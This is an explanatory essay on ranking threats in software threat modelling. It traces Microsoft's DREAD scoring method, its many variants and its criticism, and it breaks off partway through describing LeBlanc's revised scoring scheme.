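# DREAD, PASTA and the criticism of risk ratings in threat modelling

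## What threat modelling is and why threats are ranked

Threat modelling is the methodical study of a system's design to find how an attack could harm it and decide what to do about it. Software teams usually start before they write the code, because a design flaw costs less to fix then than in a finished product. This produces a description of the system and a list of threats. Teams often lack the time or money to address every threat, so they have to rank them.

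Two well-known methods for ranking threats are DREAD and PASTA. In DREAD, which came from Microsoft, the team gives each threat five scores and combines them into one. PASTA, the Process for Attack Simulation and Threat Analysis, has seven stages and ends with a ranking of attacks by how much they would harm the business. Critics object that such ratings are calculated from guesses, and other methods of choosing what to fix first have developed alongside them.

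Much of the early practice comes from Microsoft. In *The threats to our products*, Kohnfelder and Garg (1999) urged every product team there to identify threats during design. In 2002 Michael Howard, a security specialist at the company, wrote in CODE Magazine that Microsoft did not consider a product's design complete without a threat model. He said teams found about half of their security flaws through threat modelling and the rest through testing and code review.

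### The basic terms

Meier, Mackman and colleagues (2003) used a house to explain the vocabulary in *Threat Modeling*, a chapter of Microsoft's guide to securing web applications. The jewellery inside is an asset, a resource of value; in software, an asset might be the data in a database. A threat is a possible event that could damage the asset, in this case theft. An open door is a vulnerability, a weakness that makes the threat possible. A burglar walking in and taking the jewellery is an attack. Closing and locking the door is a countermeasure.

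Meier and colleagues say that a countermeasure lowers the risk of an attack but does not remove the threat. They want the threat modelling document to record both the threats a team has addressed and those it has not.

Shostack, who then ran Microsoft's threat modelling process, noted in his 2008 paper *Experiences Threat Modeling at Microsoft* that people use "threat" to mean both the attacker and what might go wrong. Ratings such as DREAD apply to what might go wrong.

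### Drawing the system and finding the threats

Before looking for threats, a team needs a picture of the system, usually a data flow diagram, which has four kinds of element. In a payroll system that employees reach through a browser, the employee is an external entity, meaning something outside the designers' control. The program on the web server is a process, the payroll database is a data store, and the arrows between them are data flows. The team then adds trust boundaries, dotted lines that separate areas with different levels of privilege, such as the public internet and the company's own network. Code that receives data from across a trust boundary should check it as if it were malicious. Shostack defended these diagrams by arguing that a great many attacks travel with the data. A typical diagram at Microsoft had between 10 and 150 elements.

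The team goes through the diagram and asks what could go wrong at each point. To guide these questions, it uses the six threat categories in Kohnfelder and Garg's STRIDE scheme, whose initials spell its name. Shostack's *STRIDE chart* (2007) matches each category with the security property that an attacker would break. In the table below, the examples of spoofing, tampering and repudiation come from MDN's *Threat modeling frameworks and tools*, a reference for web developers, and the other three come from Shostack's chart.

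| Category | Property broken | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Spoofing | Authentication | An attacker puts up a fake login page and collects passwords |
| Tampering | Integrity | A customer alters a hidden field in a checkout form |
| Repudiation | Non-repudiation | A user deletes data, denies it, and no audit trail exists |
| Information disclosure | Confidentiality | Someone publishes a list of customers on a website |
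| Denial of service | Availability | An attacker crashes a website |
| Elevation of privilege | Authorisation | A remote internet user gains the ability to run commands |

Some of the questions don't apply to some elements. Howard pointed out that an attacker cannot deny service to a person directly, only to the process, store or flow the person depends on. Microsoft later built this into "STRIDE per element", a table of the categories worth checking for each kind of element, meant for engineers with little security training.

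STRIDE's categories overlap. An attacker who reads an unencrypted password (information disclosure) can log in as its owner (spoofing), and if the owner is an administrator, the attacker also gains privileges. STRIDE also has no category for physical harm. University of Wisconsin–Madison's *Microsoft Threat Modeling and Threat Modeling Methodology* (2025), a textbook chapter co-written by one of STRIDE's originators, gives the example of a medical device that injures a patient because of a configuration error. Microsoft's current guidance, *Perform secure design review and threat modeling*, says that STRIDE is no substitute for thinking like an attacker. That may be true, but Shostack had found that advice meaningless to many engineers, and he suggested that security experts try thinking like a professional chef to experience the same difficulty.

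STRIDE doesn't measure how severe a threat is. An error message that reveals a program's location on disk and the theft of every customer record both count as information disclosure. The list of threats also grows quickly. Asking six questions about each element in a 150-element diagram would give 900 questions, and although STRIDE per element removes many of them, plenty remain. In *Threat Modeling*, a Carnegie Mellon University Software Engineering Institute survey of twelve methods, Shevchenko, Chick and colleagues (2018) called this growth STRIDE's main issue.

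### Howard's sequence, and where ranking comes in

Howard divided threat modelling into seven steps. First, a team of no more than ten people assembles, with at least one member from each development discipline. The team decomposes the application, normally with data flow diagrams and no more than four levels deep. It then determines the threats, ranks them from highest to lowest risk, and chooses how to respond to each. Finally, it picks the techniques and then the technologies to carry out each response.

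In the third step, the team goes beyond listing STRIDE letters and draws a tree for each threat, showing the conditions that would make it real. Howard called this a threat tree, though "attack tree" is now the more common name. In the payroll system, the threat at the top is that an attacker reads another employee's pay as it crosses the network. For that to happen, the traffic must be unprotected and the attacker must be able to see it. The second condition branches into ways of seeing the traffic, such as running a program that captures it or taking over a router along the way.

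Ranking is a separate step that starts only after the team has found the threats. In the 2003 guide, Meier and colleagues gave each threat a form with fields for its description, target, attack techniques, countermeasures and risk. One sample form covers an attacker who obtains login details by monitoring the network, and another covers an attacker who inserts database commands into a user name. On both forms, the risk field stays blank until the last step, when the team has the whole list.

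A team can also leave out the ranking. The process that Shostack described in 2008 has four steps (diagramming, threat enumeration, mitigation and validation), and none of them is a rating. So a team that objects to DREAD can drop it and keep using STRIDE. Ranking does depend on enumeration, however, because a team cannot rank a threat it has not found. Shevchenko and colleagues cite a study in which people using STRIDE missed threats at a moderately high rate, and a better scoring scheme would not have helped them find those threats.

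Howard offered four responses to a ranked threat: do nothing, warn the user, remove the feature, or fix the problem. He thought doing nothing was rarely right, because somebody will probably discover the flaw and the team will have to fix it anyway. He also doubted warnings, because users who see too many stop reading them. In his view, a team with no time to fix a serious flaw should remove the feature and ship it in the next version.

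### Risk as probability times damage

To rank by risk, a team needs some way to work risk out. Howard and Meier and colleagues gave the same simple formula in slightly different words:

Risk = Probability × Damage Potential

Probability here is the likelihood that the threat becomes a successful attack, and damage potential is the impact if it does. The team scores probability from 1 (very unlikely) to 10 (nearly certain) and damage potential from 1 (minimal harm) to 10 (catastrophe). The product of the two scores falls between 1 and 100, and the team can divide that range into high, medium and low bands.

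The guide then gives the example of a threat with probability 10 and damage 1, which has a risk of 10, as does a threat with probability 1 and damage 10. Meier and colleagues present this equality as a property of the method and don't discuss it further, though it deserves more attention.

Two threats with the same expected loss can call for different responses. Suppose petty fraud costs a firm $10,000 every year, and a different attack has a one-in-a-thousand chance each year of costing it $10 million. Probability times damage is $10,000 a year for both. The firm can measure the fraud, budget for it and reduce it if a control costs less than it saves. The second threat will most likely cost nothing for decades and may then put the firm out of business. A sensible manager would consider insurance, backups or a design that caps the loss, and would probably pay more than $10,000 a year for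 such protection.

Risk analysts had made this objection long before the guide appeared. Kaplan and Garrick (1981), in *On The Quantitative Definition of Risk*, called the phrase "probability times consequence" misleading, because it equates a rare disaster with a frequent nuisance, "clearly not the same thing at all". They defined risk through three questions: what can go wrong, how likely it is, and what the consequences would be. Each scenario *s* then has a probability *p* and a consequence *x*, and the risk is the whole set of these triplets:

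R = {(sᵢ, pᵢ, xᵢ)}, for i = 1, 2, …, N

An analyst can sort the scenarios by damage and add up their probabilities, starting from the worst, to get a curve showing the chance of suffering at least a given amount of damage. Multiplying each probability by its consequence and summing the results gives only the average damage. Kaplan and Garrick defined risk as the whole curve and called a single number "not a big enough concept" to convey it. They also argued that one curve is not enough, because the analyst is unsure of the probabilities. Paté-Cornell (2025), in *Quantitative Risk Analysis*, still describes risk by the probability distribution of outcomes.

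Multiplying likelihood by impact works reasonably well for some companies. A very large company that faces hundreds of unrelated threats, none of them big enough to ruin it, can expect its losses to even out, so the average is a fair guide to where the money goes. The product becomes a problem when one loss is too big to absorb. The US standards agency NIST defines risk as "typically a function of" impact and likelihood, without saying which function, so its definition doesn't require multiplication. A team that keeps the formula can at least write both scores beside the product, so that whoever chooses the response can tell a likely, minor threat from an unlikely, severe one when both score 10.

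### Severity, risk and priority

Severity is how bad a flaw is in itself. Risk also includes how likely an attack is and what harm it would do to a particular owner. Priority is a threat's place in the order of work.

The standard severity score for known software flaws is the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which runs from 0 to 10. NIST's *Vulnerability Metrics*, which explains the scores in the US vulnerability database, states that "CVSS is not a measure of risk", though it also lists the score as one factor in deciding what to repair first. The CERT Coordination Center, which handles reports of software flaws, illustrates the difference in *What is SSVC?* with a company whose software includes another supplier's flawed library but never uses the flawed part. This doesn't make the flaw less severe, but the risk to the company is small. The library's supplier probably still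 wants the flaw repaired at once.

A threat's priority can also differ from its risk. A repair costs money to test and deploy, and it may break a working system. CERT/CC's *Risk Tolerance and Response Priority* compares this "change risk" with the risk of leaving the flaw alone. Two organisations could agree on every estimate and still prioritise repairs differently, because one is more worried about a botched update than a break-in and the other is not.

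People often confuse "severity" with "risk". OWASP, a non-profit project that publishes guidance on application security, uses "severity" for the combination of likelihood and impact, which is risk. Under Microsoft's current guidance, teams rate the "security severity" of each threat to prioritise it, with no separate step for likelihood. CERT/CC complains that many organisations use CVSS as a risk metric, which its designers never intended.

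In a worked example from OWASP, a flaw's overall rating depends on which kind of impact the tester uses. The tester scores the flaw on sixteen factors from 0 to 9 and averages the scores in groups. Likelihood averages 4.375, which counts as medium. Technical impact, meaning harm to data and service, averages 7.25, which is high, so the flaw rates as high overall. Business impact averages only 2.25, and the flaw rates as low if the tester uses that figure instead. OWASP prefers the business figure whenever a team has good information about it.

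### What a ranking should do

The first requirement is that the worst threats are ranked highest. OWASP holds that fixing lesser risks does not improve the overall risk profile, even when the fixes are cheap. That goes too far, since an hour spent fixing a medium threat can remove more risk than an hour spent failing to fix a high one. Still, if the wrong threats are at the top of the list, a team will spend most of its effort on them.

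A ranking should also be the same whoever produces it. If two competent engineers order the same list differently, the order reflects the engineers more than the threats. Shevchenko and colleagues list consistent results, whoever does the modelling, as a design aim of their own institute's hybrid method. OWASP hopes that an agreed system will end arguments about priorities. But consistency is not enough, because a team that gave every threat a 5 would be consistent and learn nothing. Howard asked for realism as well when he wrote that the method of calculating risk did not matter so long as people were "realistic and consistent".

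A ranking also has to lead to a decision, even if the decision is to leave a threat alone. OWASP gives the example of a $100,000 control against fraud that costs $2,000 a year. The control would take 50 years to pay for itself, although damage to the firm's reputation could change the calculation. Other decisions need a cutoff. CIS's *Establish and Maintain a Severity Rating System and Process for Application Vulnerabilities*, one of a set of standard security controls, calls for a minimum level of security that code must meet before a team releases it. Such a cutoff is meaningful only if scores just above it differ in substance from scores just below.

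Meier and colleagues thought the simple rating was inconsistent because members of a team usually would not agree on the ratings. To address this, they added narrower questions about each threat. Microsoft used a set of five such questions, called DREAD.

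## How DREAD scores a threat

DREAD replaces the two estimates in Howard's formula with scores for damage, reproducibility, exploitability, affected users and discoverability. The team then adds or averages these scores. Nearly every description of the method includes these steps, but the scales, the meaning of each number and the cut-off for a "high" threat vary considerably.

### Where DREAD came from

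Accounts of DREAD's origin differ. David LeBlanc, who wrote *Writing Secure Code* with Howard, recalled on his Microsoft blog in 2007 that DREAD came out of the company's first security push, in which the Visual Studio team put other work aside to look for security flaws. The second edition of the book, which Jon Udell quoted in a 2004 blog post, credits STRIDE and DREAD jointly to Loren Kohnfelder, Praerit Garg, Jason Garms and Howard. *Microsoft DREAD Threat Classification* (2026), a University of Wisconsin–Madison course text, credits DREAD to Jason Taylor of the Internet Explorer team.

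These accounts may all be partly true, since one engineer could have thought of the scheme and others could have developed it. LeBlanc is the best source on the setting, because he co-wrote the book that published DREAD. The claim about Taylor is harder to check because the course text's reference for the method, listed as a Microsoft publication of March 2003, links instead to *DREAD Threat Modeling*, a page on the website of the training company Practical DevSecOps.

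The date of publication is clearer. Microsoft Press (2002) published the second edition on 4 December 2002, and Shostack (2008), in a talk on the history of threat modelling at Microsoft, listed DREAD as an addition from that time. LeBlanc places the Visual Studio push before the Windows push of early 2002, so people at Microsoft probably knew of DREAD months before the book appeared. Yet in his CODE Magazine article, written after the Windows push, Howard still multiplied criticality by likelihood and didn't mention DREAD.

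### The five questions

**Damage** measures how much harm a successful attack would do. An attack that gives someone an administrator's powers scores high, and one that leaks trivial information scores low. LeBlanc pointed out that the harm depends on the product. Any crash is probably serious for a server, but he would hardly call a flaw a vulnerability if it only let an attacker crash Notepad.

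**Reproducibility** measures how consistently an attack works. A high score means it succeeds on every attempt, while a low score means even someone who knows about the flaw struggles to repeat it. LeBlanc called this factor "reliability" and limited it to how well the attack works once the attacker has triggered it.

**Exploitability** measures how much work it takes to launch the attack. The worst case is an attack that an anonymous attacker can run from a script, because it can become a worm, a program that spreads by itself from machine to machine. The score is lower if the attacker first needs an account, an unusual configuration or some leaked information. LeBlanc had seen attacks that took a professional tester an hour or more to set up by hand.

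Reproducibility and exploitability are easily confused, but a threat can score high on one and low on the other. An attack that takes an hour to prepare but then works every time scores high on reproducibility and low on exploitability. A script that anyone can run, but that succeeds only when two operations occur within a millisecond of each other, scores low on reproducibility and high on exploitability.

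Some later versions of DREAD blur the difference between reproducibility and exploitability. In OpenStack's *OSSA Metrics*, a draft scoring guide for cloud computing software, an attack that needs only a web browser gets the maximum score for exploitability. If it is also reliable and needs no login, it gets the maximum for reproducibility too, so the ease of using a browser counts twice. In Mozilla's *Security/DraftDREAD*, a draft guide for rating browser flaws, user interaction likewise affects both scores.

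**Affected users** measures how many people the attack would harm. Meier and colleagues asked for a rough percentage of users. Microsoft's *Threat modeling for drivers*, a guide for developers of the software that connects Windows to hardware, uses the number of people instead. A flaw that harms all 200 users of a specialist product therefore scores high as a percentage but fairly low as a headcount.

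**Discoverability** measures how easy it is to find the vulnerability. A flaw scores high if it is public knowledge or closely resembles one that is, and low if finding it takes intimate knowledge of the product's internals. LeBlanc called this "perhaps the most controversial component" because somebody could publish an obscure flaw the next day.

### The original average

In the version that LeBlanc and Howard published, the team scores each factor from 1 to 10 and takes the average:

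DREAD score = (Damage + Reproducibility + Exploitability + Affected users + Discoverability) / 5

The result is also between 1 and 10. Microsoft still teaches this version in its driver guide, with an example in which a program sends a driver a sequence of commands that makes the device stop responding. The designer scores the threat as follows:

- Damage is 8, because the attack interrupts work but destroys no data.
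- Reproducibility is 10, because the device fails every time.
- Exploitability is 7, because working out the right sequence takes a focused effort.
- Affected users is 10, because every model of the device on the market has the flaw.
- Discoverability is 10, because the designer assumes that attackers will find every threat.

The scores add up to 45, so the average is 9.0, and Microsoft treats the threat as high priority.

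The 10 for discoverability does not depend on this attack, because Microsoft considers the factor difficult to estimate and advises designers to rely on the other four. The advice goes back to the book, according to Cyral, a data security company whose blog compares several versions of DREAD.

Giving every threat a 10 for discoverability ranks threats in the same order as leaving the factor out, because the 10 adds two points to every five-factor average. But the scores change. The attack on the device averages 8.75 without discoverability and 9 with it, while a threat with the lowest possible score on the other four factors averages 1 without it and 2.8 with it. A team that borrows someone else's cut-off therefore needs to know whether that person included discoverability.

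The damage score of 8 is also debatable. Mozilla's draft gives a browser crash 0 for damage if no information leaks, even though a crash, like this threat, disrupts work without destroying anything. Microsoft's driver guide doesn't define each number from 1 to 10, so the designer has to decide what deserves an 8.

Some early users found the scale too fine. In *Keep the numbers meaningful in Security Reviews*, Cogley described using DREAD on a client's system. He could not say what separated a 7 from an 8, and he found it hard to score 50 or more threats consistently. His team switched to low, medium and high, and replaced the five factors with severity and likelihood.

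### The three-level version of 2003

Meier and colleagues also reduced the scale to three levels, for much the same reason, but they kept all five factors. They described each level in a table, which reads as follows in shortened form:

| Factor | High (3) | Medium (2) | Low (1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Damage potential | Attacker subverts the security system, runs as administrator or uploads content | Sensitive information leaks | Trivial information leaks |
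| Reproducibility | Works every time, at any moment | Works only within a timing window | Very difficult to repeat, even with knowledge of the flaw |
| Exploitability | A novice programmer could do it quickly | A skilled programmer could do it and repeat it | Takes extreme skill and in-depth knowledge every time |
| Affected users | All users, the default configuration or key customers | Some users, or a non-default configuration | Very few users, an obscure feature or anonymous users |
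| Discoverability | Published information explains the attack, or the flaw is obvious in a very common feature | The flaw is in a seldom-used part, and its malicious use takes some thought to see | The flaw is obscure, and users are unlikely to work out the harm |

The team adds the five scores instead of averaging them, so the total is between 5 and 15. A total of 5 to 7 is low risk, 8 to 11 is medium and 12 to 15 is high.

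The guide contains an error that could reverse the ranking. Just before the table, Meier and colleagues suggest scoring high as 1, medium as 2 and low as 3. In the table, high is 3, medium is 2 and low is 1, and the bands make sense only with the table's numbers.

There are 3⁵ = 243 ways to answer the five questions, of which 171 give a medium total, 51 a high one and 21 a low one. Real threats won't be spread evenly over these combinations, but a large group will probably be rated medium, and the bands don't rank threats within that group. A threat that scores 2 on every question totals 10 and needs two more points to be rated high.

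Meier and colleagues then score the two threats from their sample forms, intercepted login details and SQL injection (SQL is the language of the database commands that the attacker inserts):

| Threat | Damage | Reproducibility | Exploitability | Affected users | Discoverability | Total | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intercepted credentials | 3 | 3 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 12 | High |
| SQL injection | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 2 | 14 | High |

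The individual scores come without explanation, but the table of levels suggests some likely reasons. To intercept credentials, an attacker has to get into a position to watch the traffic and know how to use monitoring software, which would take some skill. The attacker also obtains only the details of people who log in during the monitoring. With SQL injection, a novice can type commands into the user name field, and the database behind it may hold every user's records. These differences would account for SQL injection's extra point on both exploitability and affected users.

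Both threats rate as high, so a team that records only the rating loses the two-point difference. The credentials threat is also right at the cut-off between high and medium. The guide's description of medium damage is "leaking sensitive information", and a password is sensitive information, so a team member could reasonably score the damage as 2, which would lower the total to 11 and the rating to medium. Another could reasonably keep the damage score at 3 because of what an attacker could do with an administrator's password.

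The guide also allows teams to add questions, such as whether an attack would hurt the company's reputation, but it does not adjust the bands to match. Adding a sixth question therefore moves a threat that scores 2 on every question from a total of 10, which is medium, to 12, which is high.

### Later versions

The three-level version did not replace the original one. In 2004, Udell tried a free threat modelling tool, written by Microsoft's Frank Swiderski, that offered scores from 1 to 10. LeBlanc reported in 2007 that Office still used the old system and that some of Microsoft's operational groups had their own weightings. Other organisations then made further changes.

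Mozilla's draft allows scores of 0, 1, 3 and 5 for most factors and describes them in terms of a browser. A leak of personal information scores 3 for damage, and control of the browser scores 5. The score for affected users depends on the platform. A flaw on a single minority platform scores 1, and a flaw on all platforms or the majority platform scores 5. Discoverability depends largely on how the flaw became known. A flaw that Mozilla's own people found with special tools and knowledge scores 1, and a flaw with public exploit code scores 5. This is a sensible change, because it is easier to check whether exploit code is public than to estimate how hard a flaw is to find. The draft has no formula for a total and no bands.

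Another common version scores each category from 0 to 10, for a total out of 50. *What Is the DREAD Model?*, from the security training and certification body EC-Council, rates a total of 40 to 50 as critical, 25 to 39 as high, 11 to 24 as medium and 1 to 10 as low. The score descriptions suit web applications. For example, an attack that needs only a browser scores 10 for exploitability, and one that needs advanced programming and networking skills scores 2.5.

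Because some scores contain a half, totals can fall between the bands. A threat with 10 for damage, 7.5 for reproducibility, 9 for exploitability, 8 for affected users and 5 for discoverability totals 39.5, which is neither high nor critical. A team that rounds the total has to decide whether to round up to critical or down to high.

*Systemic Risk and Vulnerability Analysis of Multi-cloud Environments* (Reece, Lander and colleagues, 2023) uses almost the same bands for a patient portal spread across several cloud providers. It calculates damage as the average of three scores, which include legal and reputational harm. It also applies DREAD to subjects much broader than a single flaw, such as differences between countries' cybersecurity laws. It is unclear what DREAD's reproducibility score would mean for such a difference.

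OpenStack went back to an average out of 10, with discoverability fixed at 10, and tested its version on three security flaws that it had already rated by other means. The results were awkward:

| Flaw | Earlier rating | DREAD score | Label beside the score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Users could fill a server's disk | Critical | 6.8 | Important |
| A request could hang the network service | Medium | 7.0 | Critical |
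| Some users could read passwords in a settings file | Medium | 7.4 | Important |

The only flaw previously rated critical got the lowest score. Three flaws are too few to judge the method by, and the page is a work in progress. The text on a related page, OpenStack's *VMT Metrics*, gives the divisor for the sum as five, but the formula printed there divides by 10, which would give the worst possible flaw a 5.

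The scores of the guide's two threats depend heavily on the version of DREAD. *Threat Risk Modeling*, from the web software project In-Portal, rescores them with a version it attributes to OWASP, in which high is usually 10, medium is 5 and low is 0. The averages are 7 and 9. The table below applies the same conversion to other versions. On the scale of 1 to 5 in Montana State University's *The Basics of Software Security*, high becomes 5 and medium 3.

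| Version | Scores and method | Intercepted credentials | SQL injection |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Writing Secure Code*, with discoverability at 10 | 1–10, average | 8.0 | 10.0 |
| Meier and colleagues | 1–3, sum | 12 (high) | 14 (high) |
| In-Portal | 0–10, average | 7.0 | 9.0 |
| EC-Council | 0–10, sum | 35 (high) | 45 (critical) |
| EC-Council's scale, with discoverability at 10 | 0–10, sum | 40 (critical) | 50 (critical) |
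| Montana State University | 1–5, average | 3.8 | 4.6 |

SQL injection ranks first in every row, but the credentials threat goes from high to critical when the scorer fixes discoverability at 10, even though the threat itself is the same. If someone reports the guide's totals of 12 and 14 without naming the version, a reader who knows EC-Council's bands will think both threats are medium.

A "DREAD score of 7" is just as unclear, because it is low in the 2003 guide and low on a scale that goes up to 50, but OpenStack labelled a 7 critical. In *The DREAD Pirates*, a post on the Shostack + Friends Blog, Shostack objected that saying DREAD "can also be a 1-3 system" causes confusion. He wanted anyone who changes the method to give the new version its own name, such as DREAD 2. Until people do that, a report that uses DREAD should at least state the scale, the formula, the cut-offs and how the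 team treated discoverability.

### Who still uses it

Microsoft's driver guide still recommends the original DREAD, and the Wisconsin course text, revised in January 2026, still teaches a version with scores from 0 to 10. *QoeSiGN* (Koch, Krenn and Hofer, 2025), a study of electronic signatures in Austria's national identity system, therefore goes too far in saying that practitioners had essentially abandoned the original DREAD because of its complexity.

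Researchers also still use DREAD, often for AI systems. *Securing Educational LLMs* (2025) applies it to attacks on language models in education, and *Model Context Protocol Threat Modeling and Analyzing Vulnerabilities to Prompt Injection* (2026) applies it to a protocol for connecting such models to outside tools. *MCPThreatHive* (2026), a platform that collects threats to that protocol, uses a default formula adapted from DREAD. The formula has four weighted factors, plus multipliers that raise the score for certain threats to AI agents.

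Some software produces the scores automatically. The documentation of one AI-assisted threat modelling tool, *Risk Assessment*, gives two example threats, a fake login provider and error messages that reveal too much. The fake provider scores higher on damage and affected users, and the error messages score higher on reproducibility and exploitability. Both average 7.0, which the tool rates as high.

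It is much harder to tell how many companies use DREAD. The University of Wisconsin–Madison's text mentions "a variety of companies and government organizations" without naming any. Practical DevSecOps claims that Fortune 500 companies and the military use it, also without a source. The published examples show that people still teach DREAD, build it into tools and use it in research, but are poor evidence of how many ordinary software teams use it.

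Some methods that use DREAD's name keep little of its scoring. Koch and colleagues call their method "DREAD-like", but they score only impact and likelihood, each from 1 to 4, and multiply them. This is close to the simple formula that DREAD was meant to improve on. They also treat any threat with a 4 on either scale as high priority, whatever the product. A severe but unlikely threat with scores of 4 and 1 is therefore high priority, although its product is only 4.

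## Why Microsoft dropped DREAD, and a proposed repair

In August 2007, less than five years after *Writing Secure Code* introduced DREAD to the public, LeBlanc admitted on his Microsoft blog that neither DREAD nor STRIDE held up very well scientifically. He still thought DREAD's five factors were reasonable, but that its biggest problem was how he and Howard had combined them.

### The nuisance and the catastrophe

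LeBlanc tested the average with two imaginary flaws. One is a well-known nuisance, such as pop-up windows, which scores 1 for damage and 10 for everything else. The other would cause "the heat death of the universe" but is hard to find, so it scores 1 for discoverability and 10 for everything else.

Nuisance: (1 + 10 + 10 + 10 + 10) / 5 = 8.2

Catastrophe: (10 + 10 + 10 + 10 + 1) / 5 = 8.2

He called this "an obvious malfunction". The average gives every factor the same weight, so a flaw that does almost no damage loses as many points as one that is almost impossible to find. If the catastrophe also takes some skill to carry out and scores 7 for exploitability, its average drops to 7.6, below the nuisance's.

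A team that follows the book's advice and always gives discoverability a 10 avoids this tie, because the catastrophe then averages 10. But a catastrophe that is extremely hard to exploit, with a 1 for exploitability and 10 for the rest, still ties with the pop-ups at 8.2. That tie is a little easier to defend, since a very difficult attack is less likely, but I doubt many teams would want to treat the two as equally urgent.

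### Shostack's objections

Shostack objected to more than the averaging of DREAD scores. His 2008 paper used DREAD as an example of how Microsoft's threat modelling had become overloaded. People added steps based on their own ideas of what the process should include, without understanding the burden they would add. They included DREAD because threat modelling "obviously" needed some way to manage risk. Shostack accepted that DREAD might work for some systems. But he thought that in threat modelling that starts from the software, it added up numbers without defining their scales, which could make a judgement look like a calculation.

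The 2003 guide's table of levels partly answers this criticism, but not for the scale of 1 to 10. Shostack said in *The DREAD Pirates*, his later post on the Shostack + Friends Blog, that different people's scores were least consistent in the middle of the scale, where someone has to choose between a 6 and a 7 for damage.

That choice matters a lot if the team also sets a cut-off. Shostack gives the example of an arbitrary rule that everything above 6.5 gets fixed. A flaw whose five ratings total 32 averages 6.4 and stays in the product, while one with a total of 33 averages 6.6 and gets fixed. One engineer giving a 7 where another would have given a 6 can therefore determine whether the flaw is fixed.

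A higher discoverability score can raise a flaw's average above the threshold for fixing it, even if the software has not changed. Shostack imagined a flaw that scores 1 for discoverability on Monday and 10 on Tuesday, because somebody has described it on Full Disclosure, a public mailing list about security flaws. The nine extra points raise the average by 1.8, so any such flaw that averaged between 4.8 and 6.4 on Monday needs fixing on Tuesday.

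This caused practical problems at Microsoft. The company could use DREAD scores to rank flaws that its own teams found, but the scores were hard to apply to flaws that outsiders reported. A flaw might average 5.5 because it seemed hard to discover, yet still require a critical update once it became public. Microsoft therefore had two ranking systems, and Shostack says they repeatedly gave conflicting results. He says this is why Microsoft switched to a bug bar, a table that assigns each type of flaw a fixed severity.

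Whether a team needs two ratings is debatable. In *Threat Modeling and Risk Assessment*, a post on the Shostack + Friends Blog, Shostack recounts asking the security specialist Wendy Nather if she would evaluate a bug once in the threat model and again when the team sorts its bugs. She said yes, because threat modelling matters during design, before anyone has written the bugs. That seems right to me, since a design threat differs from a flaw in finished code, and the team knows much more about the flaw. The two ratings should then use compatible criteria, but those in DREAD and Microsoft's rules for outside reports were not compatible.

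Shostack also found the affected users score odd. He asked whether a flaw that lets an attacker run code remotely matters less in Flight Simulator than in Word. Perhaps it does "in the grand scheme of things", he wrote, but he hoped the Flight Simulator team was fixing its flaws anyway. This objection applies only to versions of DREAD that score the number of affected users rather than the percentage.

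### Doug, Tina and the end of DREAD in the SDL

Microsoft's Security Development Lifecycle (SDL) is the set of security practices the company requires of its product teams. Sullivan (2010), in *Add a Security Bug Bar to Microsoft Team Foundation Server 2010*, explained why the SDL team gave up DREAD. He described two imaginary colleagues, a developer named Doug and a tester named Tina, who score the same flaw, a form of SQL injection on a web application's administration page.

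| Factor | Doug | Doug's reason | Tina | Tina's reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Damage | 5 | An attacker could read and alter the database | 10 | An attacker could read and alter the database |
| Reproducibility | 10 | Works every time | 10 | Works every time |
| Exploitability | 2 | Takes expert knowledge and a lot of time | 10 | Free tools on the internet automate it |
| Affected users | 1 | Only a small group uses the page | 10 | That group is the administrators |
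| Discoverability | 1 | No user page links to it | 10 | An attacker could easily guess the address "admin.aspx" |
| Average | 3.8 | | 10.0 | |

Doug and Tina differ on exploitability because Tina knows something that Doug doesn't, and a short conversation would settle it. They agree on the facts about affected users but disagree about whether to count people or weigh their importance. The damage scores are the most worrying, as Sullivan noted, because Doug and Tina give identical reasons and still end up five points apart. The team would certainly fix the flaw before release if Tina found it first, but there is a good chance the product would ship with the flaw if Doug found it first.

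Sullivan's example shows that the scale allows two people to differ by this much without either making an arithmetical mistake. The example is invented, so it isn't evidence of how often real colleagues do. The SDL team at Microsoft, where DREAD was invented, concluded that it could not rely on the ratings. DREAD had therefore failed Howard's old test of being realistic and consistent.

The decision is hard to date. DREAD was already losing ground in August 2007, when LeBlanc mentioned complaints about it in Office. Shostack's four-step process of 2008 had no scoring step, and by March 2010 Sullivan was describing DREAD as an earlier initiative and the bug bar as an SDL requirement. The Microsoft Security Response Center, which handles reports of flaws in the company's products, also uses a bug bar. Microsoft has dropped DREAD from its required internal process but not from everything it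 publishes, since its driver guide still teaches the original average.

The University of Wisconsin–Madison course text says that STRIDE superseded DREAD inside Microsoft. This can't be quite right, because STRIDE is the older of the two and doesn't rank threats. The confusion may come from the bug bar, which uses the STRIDE categories as the first step in looking up a severity.

### Whether the cost of a fix should count

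Shostack's remaining complaint was that DREAD measures only half of what a team needs to know, because it leaves out what a fix would involve. A flaw may score 10 but belong to a key feature, such as macros in Office, in which case the decision goes to senior people, who leave it alone. Other flaws, such as wrong permissions on a cloud storage folder, take minutes to fix, and a low discoverability score is no reason to leave them. He admitted that other rating systems share this gap but thought DREAD made it worse by encouraging a sharp cut-off.

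Sullivan took nearly the opposite view. He listed the factors teams usually consider when sorting ordinary bugs, including how much code they would have to retest and how close the release is. He argued that none of these should affect whether a team fixes a security bug, because an attacker will exploit the flaw regardless of when the team found it.

I think Sullivan is right about severity and Shostack is right about priority. The release date doesn't make a flaw any less dangerous, and a team that lets it affect the severity rating will soon have a list that nobody trusts. But somebody still has to decide what to do this week, and that decision depends partly on how much work each fix takes, whether or not anyone writes it down. Microsoft's driver guide says that if a threat affects very few users, is unlikely to cause data loss and would take several months to mitigate, a team might reasonably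 spend the time on testing instead.

### LeBlanc's repair

LeBlanc kept the five factors but combined them differently. He first cut the scale to three levels, because he couldn't tell a 6 from a 7 for discoverability, and then divided the factors into two groups. Damage, reliability (his name for reproducibility) and affected users describe how bad a flaw is and tend to stay the same. Exploitability and discoverability depend on the situation. His example is an attack that requires logging in over the network as an ordinary user. It was nearly useless against home users of the time, most of whom had a firewall, a blank administrator password that Windows would not accept over the network, or both. The same attack could be easy inside a company's network.

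With low as 1, medium as 2 and high as 3, the first step gives a base severity from 1 to 5:

Base severity = Damage + f(Reliability, Affected users)

The function f adds 2 if the two scores sum to 5 or 6, 1 if they sum to 4, and nothing if the sum is lower. A flaw with high damage therefore has a base severity of at least 3.

The second step adds a boost from 0 to 4:

| | Discoverability low | Discoverability medium | Discoverability high |
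|---|---|---|---|
| **Exploitability low** | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| **Exploitability medium** | 0 | 1 | 3 |
| **Exploitability high** | 2 | 3 | 4 |

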